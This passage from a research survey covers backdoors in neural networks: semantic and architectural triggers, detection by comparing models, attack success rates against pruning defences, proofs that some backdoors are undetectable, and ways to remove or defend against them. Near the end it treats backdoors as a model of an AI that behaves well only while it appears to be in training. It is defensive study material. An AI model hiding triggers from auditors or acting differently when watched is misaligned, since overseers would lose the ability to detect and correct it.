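A trigger can also be something that occurs naturally in pictures. Earlier researchers made networks misclassify green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) defines such semantic backdoors by their training data. The attacker adds a set of images unrelated to the normal task, all labeled as the target class, so that the class secretly covers more than it should.

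Such images need not share a fixed pattern that an auditor could reconstruct. The neurons involved may also be ordinary, since many networks need neurons that detect green or stripes. This is the reverse of the antler problem, because here a backdoor looks like a harmless feature. If a network classifies green cars as frogs, an auditor may not be able to tell from its weights whether somebody planned this or the training photographs contained too many green frogs.

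Some attacks violate the fifth assumption by using two ordinary objects that rarely appear together. Suppose the trigger is an umbrella next to a bicycle. The umbrella neurons and the bicycle neurons each fire on many clean images, and only the combination is unusual. Checking combinations soon requires a lot of computation, because a layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs and about 22 million groups of three.

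Berta and colleagues avoid looking for a trigger and compare whole models instead. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer and orders a model from a training company. The authority knows the training data and the training recipe, so it can train its own small pool of clean and deliberately backdoored models, fewer than 30 in all. It scores the company's model θ by its median distance from the clean models $\theta_i$,

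$$s(\theta) = \operatorname{median}_i\; d(\theta, \theta_i),$$

and flags the model if the score exceeds a cut-off. The authority picks the cut-off that best separates its own models, by maximising the share of backdoored models it catches plus the share of clean models it passes.

The distance *d* compares the two models' outputs on a set of test images. The most reliable version used artificial images, which the team generated from the suspect model and pushed away from the clean data, toward the region where a semantic backdoor would be. It also required the company to use adversarial training, which makes a model robust to small changes in its input. With these settings, the method often separated clean from backdoored models completely, and it did better than existing detectors.

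This approach tests the company more than any particular model. It can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model without its training data, and it doesn't locate any neurons.

### Backdoors in the wiring

An attacker can also change a network's architecture, which determines what operations it performs and how they connect. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes networks with an extra branch that stays inactive on normal inputs and overrides the answer when the trigger appears. The backdoor's logic is in the connections, so the weights may contain nothing suspicious.

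Retraining fails to remove an architectural backdoor because the backdoor is in the network's structure, not its learned weights. In an experiment the survey describes, Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of a backdoored network and retrained it on clean ImageNet data. The architectural backdoor still worked on 96.2 percent of triggered images, while an ordinary patch backdoor fell below 2 percent after the same treatment. Pruning can remove a simple backdoor in a single layer, but it is poorly suited to a branch made of fixed operations. Trigger reconstruction may fail if the branch responds only to a combination of conditions.

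The natural check is to compare the list of operations in the delivered file with the intended design, which would reveal an extra gate or a shortcut from the input to the output. Childress and colleagues recommend this as a low-effort first step, but it requires a trustworthy copy of the design and can miss logic built into the normal layers. Inspecting the design by eye is less reliable. Only 37 percent of the professional reviewers in Langford and colleagues' user study noticed an added branch. Formal verification can prove that no input within a small distance of a given example activates the branch, but it gives no guarantee beyond that distance and is too slow for large models.

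It is unclear how common these backdoors are. The security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million versions of publicly shared models and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings of all kinds in 51,700 models. Some of these models contained branches that resemble architectural backdoors. The survey calls some cases confirmed in one passage, but it is safer to treat them as unconfirmed because, as the survey notes elsewhere, no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the branches.

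### The traces that standard attacks leave

All these failures are possible, but many attacks that researchers use still leave unusual neurons behind. Xu and Koffas measured the trigger-activated change of 512 neurons and found much higher values in backdoored networks than in clean ones, even for triggers that a person can't see. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of seven of their twelve attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

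| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 72 | 1 | 49 | 14 |
| Warped image | 99 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Different pattern for each image | 97 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reduced colour depth | 100 | 19 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Only some classes | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Triggered images made to resemble clean ones inside the network | 100 | 96 | 68 | 100 | 2 |
| Poisoned images that keep their correct labels | 100 | 97 | 49 | 98 | 95 |

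The patch is the easiest trigger to see, yet it survived pruning better than the warped image or the patterns that differ between images. Xu and Koffas suspect that a trigger that barely changes the pixels needs a stronger effect inside the network to work. This fits BAN's finding that such triggers leave more prominent features than patches do.

Each of the twelve attacks failed against at least one pruning or fine-tuning method on CIFAR-10. The paper counts an attack as failed if its success rate drops below 60 percent, which is generous to the defender, since an attack that works half the time is still dangerous. Even so, for eleven of the attacks, at least one method brought the success rate below 5 percent. The exception was the attack with correctly labelled poisoned images, which still worked on 24 percent of images after the best repair.

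This is good evidence that hiding a trigger from people doesn't by itself hide it from someone examining the network. It is weaker evidence that an auditor would have succeeded, because she doesn't know which attack she faces and so can't pick the best defence against it. The results were also worse on ImageNet, where Xu and Koffas tested three of the repair methods. One of the eight earlier attacks still succeeded more than 60 percent of the time against each of them.

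### What "undetectable" means

Experiments can show only that particular tests miss particular backdoors, and a better test might always catch them. To rule this out, cryptographers define undetectability by comparing two ways of producing a model. Let *h* be a model from an honest training procedure and $\tilde h$ one from the attacker's procedure. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test *T* satisfies

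$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[T(h) = 1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where an output of 1 means "backdoored". Efficient tests are those whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size *n*. The right-hand side is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than one over any power of *n*. In the black-box version *T* may only query the model, while in the white-box version it may read all the weights.

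Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that such backdoors exist in three settings.

| Models | What the test may see | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | All the weights and the training data | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
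| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | All the weights and the training data | Sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient method can tell pure noise from noise with a certain faint hidden structure |

Cryptographers widely believe all three assumptions, and new encryption standards rely on the hardness of lattice problems. The first result has no direct bearing on neuron-level detection, since an auditor who examines neurons can read the weights. The other two do, and the argument takes three lines:

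1. A neuron test reads the weights, may run some clean inputs, and then answers "backdoor" or "no backdoor".
2. If it runs in polynomial time, it is one of the tests *T* in the definition.
3. It must therefore flag backdoored and honest models at almost the same rate.

A test that wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models will therefore flag about 5 percent of backdoored ones, so the auditor can't use a positive result to tell them apart. This applies to future methods as well as to CLP and sparse autoencoders.

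These networks may still have compromised neurons. The definition gives *T* no triggered inputs, so someone who had the trigger might find neurons that respond to it. The theorem also doesn't rule out a program that names the right neurons. A program could list suspect neurons for every model, and the lists might be correct for the backdoored ones, but the auditor couldn't tell which lists came from backdoored models.

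Later papers qualify both white-box results. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the ReLU case, the difference between the two rates goes to zero but is not negligible in the strict sense. For the lattice case, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) states that someone without the secret can manipulate the model more effectively than the attacker can with it.

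### Extensions to modern networks

The networks in the 2022 theorems have a single hidden layer of random weights, and nobody would use them to read traffic signs. Three papers from 2026 move closer to practice:

- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove undetectability for pre-trained image classifiers if sparse PCA is hard, but the honest model in their comparison is a copy with random noise added to its weights.
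- Eggen and colleagues conjecture, without proving it, that backdoors in a ResNet and in a Vision Transformer, an image model built from attention layers, can be undetectable in practice.
- Bogdanov and colleagues prove that even tests with unlimited computing time gain almost nothing on certain deep networks with a fixed random first layer, though their backdoor yields pairs of very different inputs with nearly equal outputs instead of a label the attacker chooses.

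The noisy copy in the first paper is a limitation. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce such weights. A test could detect the added noise without contradicting the theorem, and an auditor might reasonably distrust a model that contained noise for no apparent reason. The third paper gives the strongest guarantee, but its fixed first layer excludes most image classifiers and language models in use.

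### What the theorems leave open

None of these results covers the most common case, a network trained in the usual way on poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning probably does not produce undetectable backdoors, because existing statistical tests can often detect its effects. How well neuron-level methods work on such networks is an empirical question.

A customer might also check the training instead of the model. If she prescribes the algorithm and the data, she can ask the company to prove that it followed them. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the 2022 paper identifies as a weak point. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and it is of little use when she is paying the company to decide how to train the model.

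### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove a backdoor that she can't detect, comparing this to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

Their idea comes from programs that correct themselves. Suppose that a program adds numbers modulo *n*, like hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and relies on

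$$x + y = (x + u) + (y - u).$$

She asks the program for *x* + *u*, then for *y* − *u*, and then for the sum of the two results. All three answers are correct with a probability of about 0.85³, or 61 percent. If she repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the most common result will be right about 99 percent of the time. This works even if *x* + *y* is one of the sums that the program always gets wrong, because she almost never asks for that sum directly.

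Like this program, a backdoored model is right on most inputs and wrong on a few. The defender therefore replaces the suspicious input with several random ones, each ordinary-looking on its own, and combines the model's answers. This works only if the correct answers follow a rule that connects different inputs, as addition does. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works for single inputs when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. They can produce an entire clean model for another class of rules, which includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few input variables.

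The proofs assume nothing about how the attacker built the model, and the defender never needs to look inside it. They require that the final answers be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. But they do assume a good deal about the task, and nobody knows of a simple polynomial that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs, so the method doesn't yet apply to an image classifier. The team describes its results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models.

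A simpler approach, analysed in the 2022 paper, is to run the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and average the answers. This neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. According to the 2024 paper, an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers on everything close to a chosen input, so that averaging over nearby inputs still gives the wrong answer.

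### When a defender can provably win

The undetectability theorems concern an auditor who has only the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let the defender wait until an input arrives and ask whether that input is a trigger. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function *f* and the distribution from which inputs come.
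2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which.

The random trigger is what gives the defender a chance. If the attacker could choose it, she could present the functions in either role, and nothing would show which one was the original. (The 2024 paper on removal makes the opposite choice: there the attacker picks the input, but has no control over the true labels.)

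If the defender has unlimited computing time, her best probability of winning is

$$\max\big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor and *d* is the VC dimension of the class of functions. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination, so it measures how flexible they are. If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a billion, the defender almost always wins. If it changes one input in a hundred, she may do no better than guessing.

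The defender relearns the function from the suspect function's outputs. She draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the output for the input in question. If ε is one in a million, she draws about 200,000 inputs, and the chance that they include one whose output the attacker changed is only about 18 percent. She repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's actual output, she rejects the input.

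The exact strategy takes far too long for large problems. But Christiano and colleagues show that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. The reverse is not generally true, so defence can be easier than learning.

The best example is the decision tree, which puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf with the answer. The defender runs the tree once and rejects the input if it ends up in a very deep leaf. With uniformly random inputs, a leaf after 20 questions receives about one input in a million. If the backdoor changes the tree's answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, the trigger must reach a leaf at least 20 questions deep in either the original tree or the backdoored one, because two shallower leaves would have too many inputs in common. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches such a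 leaf at most 0.1 percent of the time, so a deep leaf is strong evidence of a backdoor.

Like neuron-level detection, this defence examines how the model arrived at its answer. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include deliberately scrambled programs. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of scrambling in their proof, although a trained network could be hard to understand for other reasons.

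They study backdoors partly as a model of an AI system that behaves well only while it appears to be in training. The trigger in such a system would not be random, and the problem would have come from the same kind of learning that a voting defence relies on. They therefore put more hope in defences that examine the mechanism, but a small example by Thomas Read shows how these can fail. The example starts with a logical formula that is true when two of its *n* inputs are both true, and adds an exception for a single combination of inputs. A defence might look for the exception by checking whether any part of the formula receives an unusual combination of signals. That check would fail on a version Read found, in which every part receives every possible combination at least one time in eight.

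The same formula can also be written as

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge \dots \wedge x_{n-1}) \;\vee\; (x_n \wedge x_{n-1}),$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Now the first bracket is true on only one input in $2^{n-1}$, or about one in a million if *n* is 21, and the exception is easy to see. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender could rewrite a formula before checking it, but they know of few working defences that examine a model's mechanism in this way.
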